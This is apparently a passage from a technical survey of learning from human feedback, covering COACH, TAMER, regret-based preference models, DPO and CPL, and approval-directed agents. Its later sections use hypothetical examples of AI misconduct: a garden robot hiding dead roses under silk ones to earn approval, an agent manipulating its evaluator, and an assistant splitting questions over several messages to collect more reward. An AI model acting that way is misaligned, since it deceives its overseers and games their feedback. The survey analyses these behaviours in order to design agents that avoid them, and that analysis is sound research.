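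This is a standard policy-gradient update with human feedback in the place of the advantage. It leads to a local optimum, meaning a policy that no small change would improve, if the feedback on average satisfies

E[f] = Q(s, a) − v(s)

where v(s) can be any number that is the same for every action in the state. Such a number makes no difference on average, because the probabilities of the actions always add up to 1, so the pushes it gives to the different actions cancel out. If v(s) is V(s), the feedback is the advantage. If v(s) is zero, it is Q itself. A teacher may therefore be more generous on some tiles than on others without misleading COACH. But the differences between her responses to the available actions have to match the differences in Q, which is hard to do with two buttons.

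Shah, Halpern and colleagues (2021), in *Convergence of a Human-in-the-Loop Policy-Gradient Algorithm With Eligibility Trace*, found a gap between this theory and the COACH algorithm. COACH gives feedback on the tenth step as much weight as feedback on the first, so if the teacher's feedback is just the reward for each step, COACH acts as if the discount factor γ were 1. In their example, going left earns 4 and then 10, while going right earns 10 immediately and nothing more. Right is better when γ is below 0.6, but COACH still goes left.

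Shah and colleagues' variant, E-COACH, multiplies the feedback at step t by γᵗ. They proved that it converges whether the teacher gives one-step rewards, labels of 1 for correct and 0 for incorrect, or advantages. The algorithm adds up later feedback, which does no harm with advantages because later advantages average zero under the learner's own policy. The proof for labels compares infinite sums, so it requires feedback to continue after the learner reaches the goal, as in the never-ending task that Knox and Stone used.

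### Matching feedback to earlier actions

The real-time version of COACH applies feedback to the action taken d steps earlier, because people take about 0.2 to 0.8 seconds to react. MacGlashan and colleagues set d to 6, or about 0.2 seconds, for a robot that chose an action every 33 milliseconds.

The algorithm also keeps an eligibility trace, e, which is a fading record of recent actions. At each step it updates the trace and then the policy:

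e ← λe + ∇π(s, a)/π(s, a)

θ ← θ + αfe

With λ at 0.95, an action loses half its weight in less than half a second, while at 0.9999 an action from two minutes ago still has about 70% of its weight. The robot's trainer could use the short trace by giving +1 or −1, or the long one by giving +4, which meant something like "everything you did to get here was good."

Long traces bring back some of the risk of adding up praise. According to Wang, learning can become unstable if trainers respond very often and their feedback gives only the sign of the advantage. Suppose a dog takes the path (Q = 10) 90% of the time and the flowerbed (Q = 0) otherwise, so V is 9. The advantages are +1 and −9, which average zero when weighted by how often the dog takes each route. Their signs average +0.8, so the dog's actions just before this tile get credit for praise that was about its choice on the tile.

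### Three kinds of simulated teacher

MacGlashan and colleagues compared COACH with TAMER and Q-learning on an eight-by-five grid, where the direct route to the goal crossed six tiles the agent had to avoid. They used simulated teachers and ran each combination 99 times.

| What the teacher gave | Q-learning (γ = 0.99) | TAMER | COACH |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rewards for the goal and penalties for bad tiles | Learned well | Could fail | Poor without a trace, reasonable with one |
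| Praise for every correct action | Failed, because it avoided ending the walk | Best | Nearly as good |
| Advantages | Mostly poor | Poor at first, and 29% of runs never improved | Best |

Each algorithm did best with the feedback it was designed for, but COACH was the only one that learned reasonably well from all three kinds. Q-learning learns poorly from advantages because they change whenever the policy does. Ng, Harada and Russell proved a guarantee for added rewards, but Bahrpeyma points out that its classical form applies only to a signal that stays fixed during learning, so it doesn't cover advantages.

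Wang also varied how often the simulated teacher gave advantages as feedback. TAMER failed to converge if the teacher responded to fewer than 60% of steps, while COACH performed about equally well at 30% and above. But in all these tests, the teacher calculated the advantages from the learner's exact policy, which a person cannot see.

### Training a robot with a ball

MacGlashan and colleagues then tried COACH on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera. It could drive forwards or backwards, turn either way or do nothing. One of the co-authors trained it with a Nintendo Wii controller, using a pink ball and a cylinder with an orange top. The robot learned five behaviors:

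- approach the ball when it was far away and back off when it was near
- hide from the ball, by backing off when it was near and turning away when it was far
- follow the ball
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder
- drive to the cylinder

Each took less than two minutes, including the time to check that it worked.

TAMER, with the same image features, learned only the first three. The trainer taught the other two in parts. For going back and forth, the trainer taught the robot what to do with each object separately and then showed it both, but by then TAMER had partly forgotten what to do with the ball. For driving to the cylinder, the trainer first taught the robot to follow the ball, then used the ball to lure it to the cylinder and gave feedback of +4. TAMER could not learn from this because it credits feedback only to very recent actions.

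MacGlashan and colleagues traced the forgetting to how TAMER uses numbers, and set up a case to demonstrate it. The robot was supposed to stay still whenever it saw the ball and drive forward if it saw only the cylinder. The trainer taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, which added up to a large signal, and then taught it to drive towards the cylinder. With both objects in view, the robot correctly stayed still, but when the trainer gave it a single reward for this, it drove forward.

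The single reward for staying was weaker than TAMER predicted, so its prediction for staying fell below its prediction for driving, much as the dog went back to its clumsy step when praise faded. In COACH, any positive feedback for staying makes staying more likely.

This is a weakness in TAMER when praise fades, but the robot study is only a demonstration. The trainer knew how the algorithms worked and deliberately used the techniques that COACH was designed to learn from. MacGlashan and colleagues describe the results as qualitative and give no success rates over repeated trials. A member of the public who teaches differently might find the two algorithms more evenly matched.

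### Where the advantage fits badly

A teacher whose feedback expresses an advantage has to know what the learner usually does. MacGlashan and colleagues acknowledge that she would have to "peer inside" the learner to know this exactly, so in practice she estimates it from the learner's actions. If she hasn't noticed that the dog has improved, she will keep praising the long way round after its advantage has become negative. They suggest studying how people's estimates of a policy differ from the actual policy.

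The exact definition also may not match how people judge actions. Q is calculated as if the learner carries on in its usual way after the action, mistakes included. In the dog experiment, a dog that always crosses the grass would gain nothing by stepping left first, because it would then walk back and cross the grass anyway, two steps later. By the exact definition, the step's advantage was therefore probably negative, yet on average people rewarded it. They seem to have seen it as the start of a better route.

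The group whose dog had always taken the passable route doesn't fit either. The step was what their dog already did, so its advantage was zero, but they gave it the lowest average. Perhaps they had already scolded the dog for it twice and were comparing the step with what they expected the dog to have learned by then, rather than with its current behavior.

*Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* offers a rival model. *Widening the Pipeline in Human-Guided Reinforcement Learning* (2020) also speaks of advantage, but measures an action against the one that the learner's network currently rates best. Praise then means that the action is as good as any other, regardless of how the learner usually behaves. With the Q values of 0, 5 and 10, and the passable step in the middle, the two models make different predictions. Only the signs are comparable with people's responses:

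| The dog's first two walks | Compared with usual behavior | Compared with the best action | Mean response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +5 | −5 | +9.8 |
| Passable | 0 | −5 | −18.3 |
| Good | −5 | −5 | −10.8 |

People rewarded the formerly bad dog even though its action wasn't the best one, and they punished the consistently passable dog even though it was behaving as usual. Neither comparison with the best action nor comparison with usual behavior explains both results. The experiment shows that the learner's history matters, but people may use a standard somewhere between the two. Wang concedes that human feedback is richer and less predictable than the advantage function and that better models may exist.

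To judge an action by its advantage, a teacher also needs a goal. An advantage is a judgment of a single action, but it is the difference between two expected returns, so it depends on what will be rewarded later and how much later rewards count. An owner can't say that going the long way round is better than going through the flowerbed without some idea of what the walk is for. COACH doesn't have to plan, because the teacher has already looked ahead. But it still converges to a policy that maximizes, at least locally, the rewards the teacher had in mind when she judged the actions.

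### Learning from the screen

The researchers had designed the TurtleBot's image features by hand. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Policy-Dependent Human Feedback* (2019), Arumugam, Lee and colleagues replaced these features with a neural network so that an agent could learn from images in the video game Minecraft. Their version, Deep COACH, learns to compress the images before training starts, as Deep TAMER does.

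Deep COACH also stores feedback for reuse. Each stored item is a run of up to ten steps that ends with a response from the trainer, and the agent learns from 16 of these at a time. Another addition keeps the action probabilities close together, so that a few responses are enough to change which action the agent prefers. Arumugam and colleagues feared that a trainer might otherwise see no effect and give up.

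Two of the researchers trained agents on two tasks in a room of ten by ten blocks: reaching a gold block in the middle and walking clockwise around the edge. The second task is awkward for a reward-maximizer, because an agent rewarded at each corner could stay at one. Deep COACH learned both tasks in 10 to 15 minutes from fewer than 100 responses. The original COACH, given the same compressed images, sometimes got stuck on one action, and no amount of feedback could change that.

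Deep TAMER learned to reach the gold block too. On the walk around the room it kept stopping, and in some trials it lost what it had learned and never recovered. Deep COACH also had lapses but nearly always recovered. The trainers gave less feedback as the agents improved, as MacGlashan and colleagues would expect, but they did so with Deep TAMER as well.

These results come from five trials of one task and three of the other, with trainers who knew the algorithm. Arumugam and colleagues also slowed the game down to give the trainers time to react. They left tests with ordinary users to later work.

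Deep COACH is based on the idea that a trainer's feedback depends on the agent's current policy, but two of its features fit poorly with that idea. First, the agent always takes its most likely action, so that the trainer can see which one it favors. She will think the agent strongly favors that action when its policy may give other actions almost the same probability, and she will compare its actions with the wrong baseline. Second, the algorithm reuses stored feedback, which goes out of date as the policy changes. It corrects for how likely the agent now is to repeat an old action, but it leaves the old feedback unchanged. It can therefore go on learning from praise for a step that the trainer would now criticize.

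### Removing a baseline that moves

Research on what evaluative feedback measures has continued, often with simulated ratings instead of human ones. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (2025) tested two ways to simulate a person's ratings of short stretches of behavior. One used the task's true reward. The other measured how far the behavior fell short of what an expert would have achieved, which again compares it with the best behavior and not with what the learner usually does. The true reward could give a stronger signal, and the main experiments used it. This comparison gives some evidence about which ratings are useful to an algorithm but doesn't show which ones people give.

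*Pref-GUIDE* used ratings from 50 people who had watched agents learn three games, including one where the agent searches for treasure. The same person often gave very different ratings to nearly identical moments at least 100 steps apart. The researchers suggest that people reward an agent for exploring at first and later expect it to head for the goal. The ratings fit that explanation, but lapses of attention could also account for them, because the researchers, unlike MacGlashan and colleagues, did not vary the agents' history while keeping the action the same.

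Their remedy turns ten consecutive ratings, which cover about five seconds, into 45 pairs. In each pair, the behavior with the higher rating counts as better, but ratings that differ by less than 5% of the scale count as a tie. If a rating is the quality of the behavior minus a standard that moves slowly, the standard is nearly the same for both behaviors in a pair, so comparing them removes nearly all of its effect without a model of how people's standards change.

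The researchers trained a reward model on these pairs, and the agent kept learning from it after the person left. With the 15 people who scored highest on cognitive tests, this worked better in all three games than a model that predicted the ratings directly. With all 50 people, it did slightly worse in the treasure game. Comparing ratings within a few seconds can remove a slow drift, but it can't correct careless ratings. Combining the models of all 50 people by vote gave the best results, and in two of the games it also beat expert-designed rewards.

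## Preference comparisons in language-model training

*Pref-GUIDE* takes ratings that a person has already given and turns them into comparisons. Developers of language models usually ask for comparisons from the start, by showing a person two answers to the same request and having her pick the better one. But the developers can't tell from her choice whether she picked an answer because it brought more reward or because it showed better judgment.

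### From a choice to a number

The standard way to use such choices goes back to *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017), in which Christiano, Leike and colleagues trained agents without any reward from the environment. A person compared two trajectory segments, which are stretches of an agent's behavior, and the researchers assumed that her choices came from a hidden reward function r. If R₁ and R₂ are the sums of r over the two segments, then

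P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(R₁ − R₂))

The formula applies the S-shaped curve from Ho and colleagues' Bayesian learner to the difference between two sums of r. Equal sums give each option a 50% chance of being chosen. A difference of 1 gives the option with the higher sum a 73% chance, and a difference of 3 gives it 95%. Training adjusts a model of r until the formula gives a high probability to the choices people made. A reinforcement learning algorithm then searches for behavior that maximizes this learned reward.

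In *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) propose that people prefer the segment with less regret, meaning the one that departs less from the best available decisions, rather than the one with the larger sum of reward. Knox and his coauthor Stone had earlier found positive reward cycles in their trainers' feedback.

To define regret, let V*(s) and Q*(s, a) be the state and action values for an agent that acts as well as possible from then on, and let A* = Q* − V* be the optimal advantage. A* is 0 for the best action in a state and negative for any worse one. The regret of a segment is the total shortfall over its steps:

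regret = sum of [V*(s) − Q*(s, a)] = −(sum of A*)

P(1 preferred to 2) = 1/(1 + e^−(regret₂ − regret₁))

In one example, an agent loses 1 point per step until it reaches a goal. Suppose the goal is five steps away, so V* is −5 at the start. One path takes two steps towards the goal and the other takes two steps away from it.

| Path | Summed reward | V* where it ends | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps towards the goal | −2 | −3 | −5 − (−2 − 3) = 0 |
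| Two steps away from the goal | −2 | −7 | −5 − (−2 − 7) = 4 |

The summed-reward formula predicts that people will choose each path half the time, while the regret formula predicts that they will choose the path towards the goal 98% of the time.

The formulas also differ in how they account for luck. Buying a winning lottery ticket gives a high summed reward, but it has positive regret because buying the ticket was still a poor decision. The formulas give the same probabilities if nothing depends on chance and both segments start in the same state and run until the task ends.

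Regret measures an action against the best one available. MacGlashan and colleagues proposed that people instead measure it against what the learner usually does. The choice of baseline matters less for comparisons than for praise, because the baseline cancels out when a person compares two actions in the same state. The comparison still depends on what the person expects the agent to do afterwards.

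### What people preferred in a delivery game

Knox and colleagues tested both formulas with people recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk. The participants learned a game in which a van drives around a ten-by-ten grid. Reaching the destination earned 50 dollars and hitting a sheep cost 50. Each cell of road cost 1 or 2, a roadblock cost 1 more, and a coin was worth 1. After practicing, each person compared 40 to 50 pairs of segments. The researchers removed people who had misunderstood the game or preferred hitting a sheep, which left 1,812 preferences from 50 people.

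Each formula's score is its average log loss, which is lower when the formula gives a higher probability to the choices people made. The last column shows the loss converted into a rough typical probability.

| Prediction | Log loss | Probability given to the actual choice |
|---|---|---|
| Always 50% | 0.69 | 50% |
| Summed reward | 0.62 | 54% |
| Regret | 0.57 | 57% |

Regret predicted people's choices better than summed reward did, although neither formula predicted them well. A separate test supports the idea that people look ahead. Among pairs with the same difference in summed reward, people still tended to prefer the segment that improved the van's position more.

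The regret formula also needed fewer comparisons. Knox and colleagues divided the preferences into equal sets and learned a reward function from each. The regret formula led to near-optimal driving more often with sets of about 18 to 90 preferences, and both formulas always led to it with sets of about 180 or more. The researchers had already collected a second batch of comparisons solely to help the summed-reward formula, which had produced driving worse than random without that batch.

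The participants knew what every event was worth, so they could have judged by adding up the rewards. This makes the result fairly convincing for a small game. But the regret formula assumes that people can recognize a good decision, which is less likely in a task where they have little expertise.

### A reward model that has learned judgments

By this time, many systems had learned successfully under the summed-reward assumption. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2023) offer an explanation in *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward*. The summed-reward and regret formulas both add up a number g for each step and apply the same curve to the difference between the two totals. Training finds the g that best fits people's choices, which is r if people judge by summed reward and A* if they judge by regret. Because the program is the same in both cases, a designer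 may mistake a model of A* for a reward model.

The relation between the two follows from the definition of Q*. If the agent takes action a, gets reward r and arrives in state s′, then Q*(s, a) = r + γV*(s′). Subtracting V*(s) gives

A*(s, a) = r + γV*(s′) − V*(s)

If the next state is random, the right-hand side is an average over the possible next states. The two V* terms form a potential-based shaping reward with V* as the potential, so adding them to r doesn't change the best policy.

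We can also see more directly that an exact A* is safe to maximize. It is never above zero, and in every state at least one action scores exactly zero. An agent that collects A* as reward can therefore get a total of at most zero, which it reaches by always taking a best action. No loop can give it a positive total, and the value of γ makes no difference because the agent can't make up for a bad action later.

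The two garden tiles show what happens when the learned scores aren't exact. Suppose the dog's true reward is −1 per step and γ is 1. Then V* is −1 on tile B, next to the house, and −2 on tile A.

| Step | True reward | A* | A* + 1.25 |
|---|---|---|---|
| From B into the house | −1 | 0 | +1.25 |
| From B back to A | −1 | −2 | −0.75 |
| From A to B | −1 | 0 | +1.25 |
| Round trip from B to A and back | −2 | −2 | +0.5 |

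Comparisons between segments with the same number of steps can't rule out the scores in the last column, because an extra 1.25 per step raises both totals equally and leaves every predicted choice unchanged. But a dog that maximizes the total of these scores will now walk back and forth forever, while one that takes the highest-scoring action at each step will still go into the house.

Uneven errors in the learned scores can have the same effect. Knox and colleagues looked at the highest total that any loop would earn under a learned model. If that total is positive, an agent that adds up the scores will never finish the task. If it is negative, the agent will finish even in a task where it should keep going.

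They checked this in 1,080 runs on 90 small grids, using simulated preferences based on regret. Each run compared an agent that maximized the total of the learned scores with one that took the highest-scoring action. The two performed differently in only 75 runs, and in 73 of these the total score of the best loop correctly predicted which would do better. In the other two, both agents were close to optimal. Treating judgments as reward was therefore usually harmless in these small tasks, and its failures were consistent with positive reward cycles.

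A partial remedy is to include segments that continue after the task has ended, with a reward of zero for each further step. These segments give the model a fixed point of comparison, and including them moved the best score in each state closer to zero. They resemble the never-ending tasks that Knox and Stone used.

On 100 grids, Q-learning needed less experience with the learned scores than with the true reward, because the best action already has the highest score and the agent doesn't have to learn the consequences of its actions. But if people judge by regret, the designer can skip Q-learning and have the agent take the highest-scoring action. Knox and colleagues warn against concluding that the summed-reward assumption is safe, because the learned scores often contain an arbitrary bias towards finishing a task or avoiding its end.

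### One answer as one action

Developers who train a language model on human comparisons usually start with a model that has already learned from good examples. They collect people's comparisons of its answers and fit a reward model to those comparisons. They then use reinforcement learning to adjust the language model so that its answers score highly under the reward model, with a penalty for drifting too far from the starting model.

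The reward model scores a complete answer, so the whole answer is one action and each segment has a length of one. Training ignores whatever the user might write next, which amounts to setting γ to 0. The best answer is then the one with the highest g, whether g is a reward or an optimal advantage. Each answer gets a single score, so the model can't collect more by looping, and a constant bonus raises all scores equally. The reward and verdict readings therefore lead to nearly the same behavior here.

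The language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and the reinforcement learning algorithm may treat each token as a step. But the reward model scores only the finished answer, so the language model receives no approval along the way.

One person comparing answers might choose the one that is more useful right now, and another the one that is likely to lead to a better conversation. Knox and colleagues point out that developers used this method, which scores each answer on its own, for conversational systems such as ChatGPT. If the scores are rewards, the developers needed to justify ignoring later turns, and they did not. If the scores are optimal advantages, no justification is needed, because the person choosing has already taken later turns into account.

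Suppose a developer uses the same scores to train an assistant over whole conversations. A user wants to book a flight, and the reward model gives about +1 for any sensible reply. An assistant that asks about the date, airport, airline, seat and meal in five separate messages gets five times the reward it would get for asking about them all at once. Exact optimal advantages would not create this incentive, because a sensible reply would score 0 and a needless one would score below 0.

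### Learning the policy without a separate reward

Two methods avoid the problem of a drifting reward by never fitting a separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, start from the usual aim of getting a high reward without drifting far from the reference model. For a request x and an answer y, the best policy for that aim is

π*(y | x) = π_ref(y | x) × e^(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

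Here π_ref is the reference model, β sets the strength of the penalty for drifting, and Z(x) makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y | x)/π_ref(y | x)] + β log Z(x)

Z(x) is very hard to calculate because it is a sum over all possible answers. But it is the same for both answers to a request, so it cancels when the preference formula subtracts one answer's reward from the other's. The remaining formula contains only the probabilities that the two models give to each answer. Direct preference optimization (DPO) therefore adjusts the language model itself until these probabilities fit people's choices.

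Suppose β is 0.5 and training has doubled the probability of one answer and halved that of the other. The first answer's score is then higher by 0.5 × log 4, so the formula predicts that people will prefer it 67% of the time. If they prefer it more often than that, training will push the two probabilities further apart.

In tests with models of up to 6 billion parameters, direct preference optimization (DPO) did at least as well as standard reinforcement learning at controlling the sentiment of text, summarizing, and answering single requests. DPO still assumes that a hidden reward explains people's choices, but that reward is now implicit in how far the trained model has moved from the reference model.

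A later paper worked out what this implicit reward means for individual tokens. Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, treat the text so far as the state and the next token as the action. With no discounting, they show that

β log[π*(a | s)/π_ref(a | s)] = r(s, a) + V*(s′) − V*(s)

The right-hand side is again the optimal advantage, except that V* now includes the penalty for drifting from the reference model. DPO's derivation assumes that people compare rewards, but for each token DPO learns how good that token is compared with the best way to continue.

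Contrastive preference learning, or CPL, begins with regret instead. Hejna, Rafailov and colleagues (2023), in *Contrastive Preference Learning*, use a form of reinforcement learning in which the agent also gets credit for keeping its choices varied. Under that objective, the optimal advantage has a simple relation to the best policy:

A*(s, a) = α log π*(a | s)

The constant α sets the weight given to variety. Substituting α log π into the regret formula gives a prediction of people's choices that depends only on the policy. CPL adds up α log π over each segment, giving later steps less weight if γ is below 1, and adjusts the policy to give the preferred segments higher totals. The same arbitrary bonus can't be added to every action, because raising every log-probability by the same amount would make the probabilities add up to more than 1.

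Hejna and colleagues show that a form of DPO is the special case of CPL in which both segments are one step long and start in the same state. CPL can also learn from longer segments, and they tested it with 64-step segments on six simulated robot tasks, such as opening a drawer. When the policy received numerical readings of the scene and each segment appeared in only one comparison, CPL did better than earlier methods on five of the six tasks. With camera images and equally few comparisons, CPL performed about as well as a method that first learned a reward function, but it trained in 10 hours instead of 16.5 and had less than a quarter as many parameters.

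Those tests used preferences simulated from regret, which suits CPL. With 100 or 500 real human preferences per task, CPL was clearly the best of three methods on one simulated walking or hopping task and clearly the worst on another. Hejna and colleagues suspect that the preferences for the second task came from one person following fixed rules, which may not have matched regret. CPL also requires the designer to know how much the person discounts the future.

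In *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026), Kim, Cho and colleagues apply a version of regret to answers with several reasoning steps. They argue that someone who reads half a solution imagines how it will continue. Their measure is V*(s) − Q^μ(s, a), where μ is the model that wrote the rest of the solution. A step can therefore have high regret because the model that took it was likely to make mistakes later. This measure resembles the advantage used by MacGlashan and colleagues, who assume that the learner will keep acting as it usually does.

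Kim and colleagues tested their method, RePO, on models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters. On AlpacaEval 2, where another language model judges the answers, the larger model won 55% of comparisons when trained with RePO and 33% when trained with DPO, after an adjustment for length. KTO, which learns from labels on single answers, reached 52% and did better than RePO on another test, Arena-Hard. The preferences in this experiment were synthetic, and those in a second experiment, on mathematics, were based on whether the answers were correct. The results support regret as a useful training objective, but they don't show that people judge language models by regret.

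### Preferences over conversations and agent tasks

In 2023, Hejna and colleagues knew of no dataset of human preferences that covered several steps of a conversation with a language model. Work on agents has since made the choice of what to compare a practical question, though language models, rather than people, now often make the comparisons.

*OffSeeker* (2026) trains agents for long research tasks by comparing whole attempts. A language model scores several attempts at each task for logic, factual accuracy and overall quality. The researchers then pair the two best attempts with the two worst and train on about 21,000 such pairs using DPO. Because the attempts start from the same request and run to the end, summed reward and regret should rank them the same way, apart from luck. The designer doesn't have to choose between the two measures, but credit assignment is harder because a preference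 for one attempt doesn't show which of its steps were good. *Agentic Multi-Turn Reasoning* (2026) also describes this kind of training signal as coarse.

Comparing single actions gives more precise feedback. *Agentic-DPO* (2026) takes a situation from an expert's attempt and compares the expert's action with the one the model in training would take. The model learns which action was right without trying either one, but the method assumes that the expert's action is always better. It would punish a good alternative that the expert didn't choose, much as Cederborg and colleagues' simulated teacher did in Pac-Man.

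*Step-Level Preference Learning for Generative Agents in Social Simulations* (2026) asked people to compare possible decisions for agents in a simulated society. Only one person judged each decision, so there is no measure of how often people would agree. The researchers suggest combining these judgments with preferences over whole attempts.

Attempts at an agent task can also differ in length and structure. In *Mobile GUI Agent Privacy Personalization with Trajectory Induced Preference Optimization* (2026), agents operate phone apps for users with different attitudes to privacy. A user's preference may add steps, remove them or change their order, so the steps of two attempts don't match one to one. If a model sums reward over steps, a constant bonus per step cancels only when the two attempts have the same length, so comparisons between long and short attempts can help to reveal it.

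An agent loses points for needless steps only if the designer's scoring method counts them. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) introduces a test of how well assistants clear up ambiguous requests. The test scores the whole conversation on whether the assistant found out what the user meant, how many turns it took and whether its questions were useful. Models with similar success rates got quite different scores, partly because some asked unnecessary questions. An assistant that spread its questions about a flight over five messages would lose points for the extra turns.

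### Changing what people compare

A designer can try to get people to follow a given preference formula instead of looking for one that fits their preferences. Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tested this with the delivery game in *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*. All participants learned the same rewards, so the researchers were trying to change only how people used those rewards to compare two paths.

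In the first experiment, 39 people saw the summed reward of each path on the screen, 43 saw its regret, and 42 saw neither. This experiment shows what is possible, but a designer who could display those numbers would already know the reward function. In the second, ten people per group learned to calculate one of the two quantities and practiced using it. In a variant, people then compared paths in a different game with different rewards.

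The simplest experiment changed only the question, with nine people per group. The neutral question was "Which path do you prefer?" To encourage people to compare the paths by summed reward, the researchers asked "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" To encourage people to compare them by regret, they asked "Which path reflects better decision-making?"

| Change | Shift towards summed reward | Shift towards regret |
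|---|---|---|
| Showing the numbers | Significant | Significant |
| Training in the same game | Significant | Significant |
| Training, then a different game | Significant | None |
| Rewording the question | Small but significant | Slight, not significant |

Training people to calculate regret may have failed to carry over to the new game because it was tiring. People trained this way reported more trouble concentrating than those who had learned to add up rewards. They also had less room to change, because in the new game regret fitted even the untrained group's choices better than summed reward fitted the choices of people trained to use it. This result agrees with the 2022 study and suggests that regret is closer than summed reward to how people judge without instruction.

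In most cases, the shifted preferences also produced better reward functions when the learning algorithm assumed the matching formula. The exception was training people to use summed reward in the same game. Their choices followed the formula closely, but the learned reward functions performed worse than those from untrained people. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues attribute this to the information that summed-reward preferences leave out. Without that information, the preferences may not determine the best policy, however closely people follow the formula.

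Wording can also have unintended effects. In a version of the game with tunnels that led to random places, the researchers asked one group "Which path do you prefer to start with?" to make them consider both the reward so far and where the van had ended up, including good or bad luck. The question instead produced a significant shift towards regret, which disregards luck. The question about decision-making, which was meant to encourage regret, had no significant effect. Each group had only ten people, so other wordings might well turn out differently.

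Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suggest deliberately collecting preferences about both outcomes and decisions. Preferences about outcomes can teach a system that winning a lottery is better than losing, while preferences about decisions can teach it that buying the ticket was a mistake.

Some recent tests of agents tell people exactly what to compare. In *RideWay* (2026), people see two successful attempts at the same task and choose the more efficient one, defined as the one without avoidable detours. They must ignore tone and politeness. They see the full transcripts but no step count, so that they can judge whether an extra step was a necessary check. These instructions come close to asking people to compare regret. *PADMÉ* (2026) has people compare two conversations on a single named criterion and tells them that a conversation can fail the task and still be the better one.

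## Agents that take the action their overseer would rate highest

People gave most of the judgments described so far quickly, after watching a robot for a moment or reading two transcripts. In the December 2014 essay *Approval directed agents*, Paul Christiano, who later led the work on learning from comparisons of trajectory segments, proposed an agent that estimates how a person, whom he calls the overseer, would rate each possible action if she considered it at length. The agent then takes the action with the highest expected rating.

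Christiano's follow-up essay, *Abstract approval-direction*, defines V(a) as the extent to which the overseer would consider action a to be good "upon reflection". The agent picks the action that maximizes V(a).

An agent that takes the action its overseer would rate highest treats approval as a judgment of the action. Its discount factor γ is in effect 0, as in TAMER. But TAMER predicts the signal its trainer would actually send, while this agent predicts the rating its overseer would give if asked, and she may never be asked.

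### One garden, three agents

A made-up example shows how this agent differs from one that pursues an outcome and from one that seeks future approval. A robot looks after its owner's roses. Every evening she glances out of the window and rates its work from 0 to 1. One morning the robot finds that the roses are diseased. It can tell her and use an ordinary spray, use a banned pesticide that works better, or cover the dying plants with silk roses.

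| Action | Chance the roses survive | Total of her next ten evening ratings | Her rating of the action after careful thought |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tell her and use the ordinary spray | 70% | 6 | 0.9 |
| Use the banned pesticide | 95% | 7 | 0.2 |
| Put out silk roses | 0% | 9 | 0 |

A robot whose goal is to keep the roses alive uses the pesticide. A robot that maximizes future approval puts out the silk roses. The approval-directed robot tells the owner and uses the ordinary spray.

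The approval-directed robot may be able to predict every number in the table, but only the last column affects its choice. Tomorrow's ratings matter only if the owner would take them into account when judging today's action. For example, if she would not want to hear bad news on the eve of a wedding, the robot would wait a day to tell her.

Steven Byrnes (2026), in *"Act-based approval-directed agents", for IDA skeptics*, describes a similar contrast that Abram Demski drew in 2018. An agent that maximizes a person's evaluation has a reason to manipulate her, because she will give it a high score afterwards. An agent that chooses plans by her present judgment doesn't have this reason, because she would now give a low score to a plan to brainwash her. (An action could still affect its own rating in other ways, which is a separate problem.)

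Byrnes thinks people sometimes choose this way. For example, a man who takes pride in his honesty may greatly admire a friend who also values honesty. The man could win his friend's approval by tricking the friend into thinking he is honest, but the plan appalls him because he imagines what the friend would think of it now. This suggests that an intelligent mind can have such a motive. Byrnes doesn't claim to know how to build it into a machine, and he accepts that other motives sometimes outweigh it in people.

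### How a one-step agent can look ahead

The agent compares only the actions available to it now, but its behavior can be far-sighted because the overseer can look ahead. Christiano recommends that the overseer give a higher rating to the action she expects to have better consequences. If her ratings equaled the optimal action values Q*, an agent that always took the top-rated action would act like a perfect planner with her goals.

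Suppose the best cure for the roses is to dig them up, replace the soil and plant them again. Digging them up makes the garden worse, but the owner can approve of it because she knows what it is for. She has to approve of the later steps too, or the robot will leave the roses dug up. She should therefore consider what she is likely to approve tomorrow before she rates the digging today. In MONA, Farquhar and colleagues also rely on the overseer, rather than the agent, to look ahead.

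The overseer also has to account for the agent's uncertainty when she chooses her ratings. In one of Christiano's examples, the agent is about to drive across a bridge that it thinks has a 1% chance of collapsing, and it believes the overseer knows whether the bridge is safe. If she always gives 1 to the action that is in fact best and 0 to the others, crossing has an expected rating of 0.99, so the agent crosses.

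She can prevent this by rating the decision based on what the agent knew, so a reckless crossing gets a low rating even if the bridge holds. Like the regret measure of Knox and colleagues, this disregards luck. Or she can make her ratings reflect the stakes. If she gives 0 for driving onto a bridge that collapses, 1 for crossing a safe one, and 0.999 for an unnecessary detour, the agent takes the detour, because crossing still has an expected rating of only 0.99. Christiano suggests doing both.

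### What the designer can leave open

The designer of an outcome-seeking agent has to specify a utility function, which assigns a number to every possible outcome. For a very capable agent, these outcomes could include futures billions of years long and stranger to us than our world would be to the first farmers. Christiano argues that a person would need to know more than humanity does now, and be much wiser, to judge such futures reliably.

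To judge an action, the overseer needs to know only what the agent knows. Suppose a diamond is in one of two boxes, and the agent's evidence favors box A. If the overseer thinks about the same evidence for as long as the agent can, she can say which box is more likely to contain the diamond without finding out where it is. The agent can't do better than follow her judgment.

The designer also doesn't have to settle philosophical questions in advance, such as how a rational agent should make decisions, what probabilities it should start with, and how it should treat infinite values or tiny chances of enormous payoffs. An outcome-seeking agent with the wrong answer might keep it forever. With an approval-directed agent, if a theory recommended something that people recognize as repugnant, the overseer would rate that action poorly. The agent can also revise its own methods, or even change its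 overseer, if its current overseer would approve.

The same reasoning applies to inferring people's goals from their behavior (inverse reinforcement learning). Designers need some standard for comparing versions of this technique. In *learn policies or goals*, Christiano suggests making that standard explicit by judging a technique on how well it helps the agent find actions with high approval. The agent can then improve the technique or use another one.

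The same rule applies to shutdown. Suppose the overseer tells the agent to turn itself off, but the agent thinks it could serve her better by continuing. It shuts down if she would rate that higher. She might make an exception for an emergency, but only if the agent had good enough evidence. The agent therefore defers to her without having to doubt its own reasoning. Christiano admits that this leaves open how a reasoner should allow for its own possible mistakes, since the agent passes that question to the overseer.

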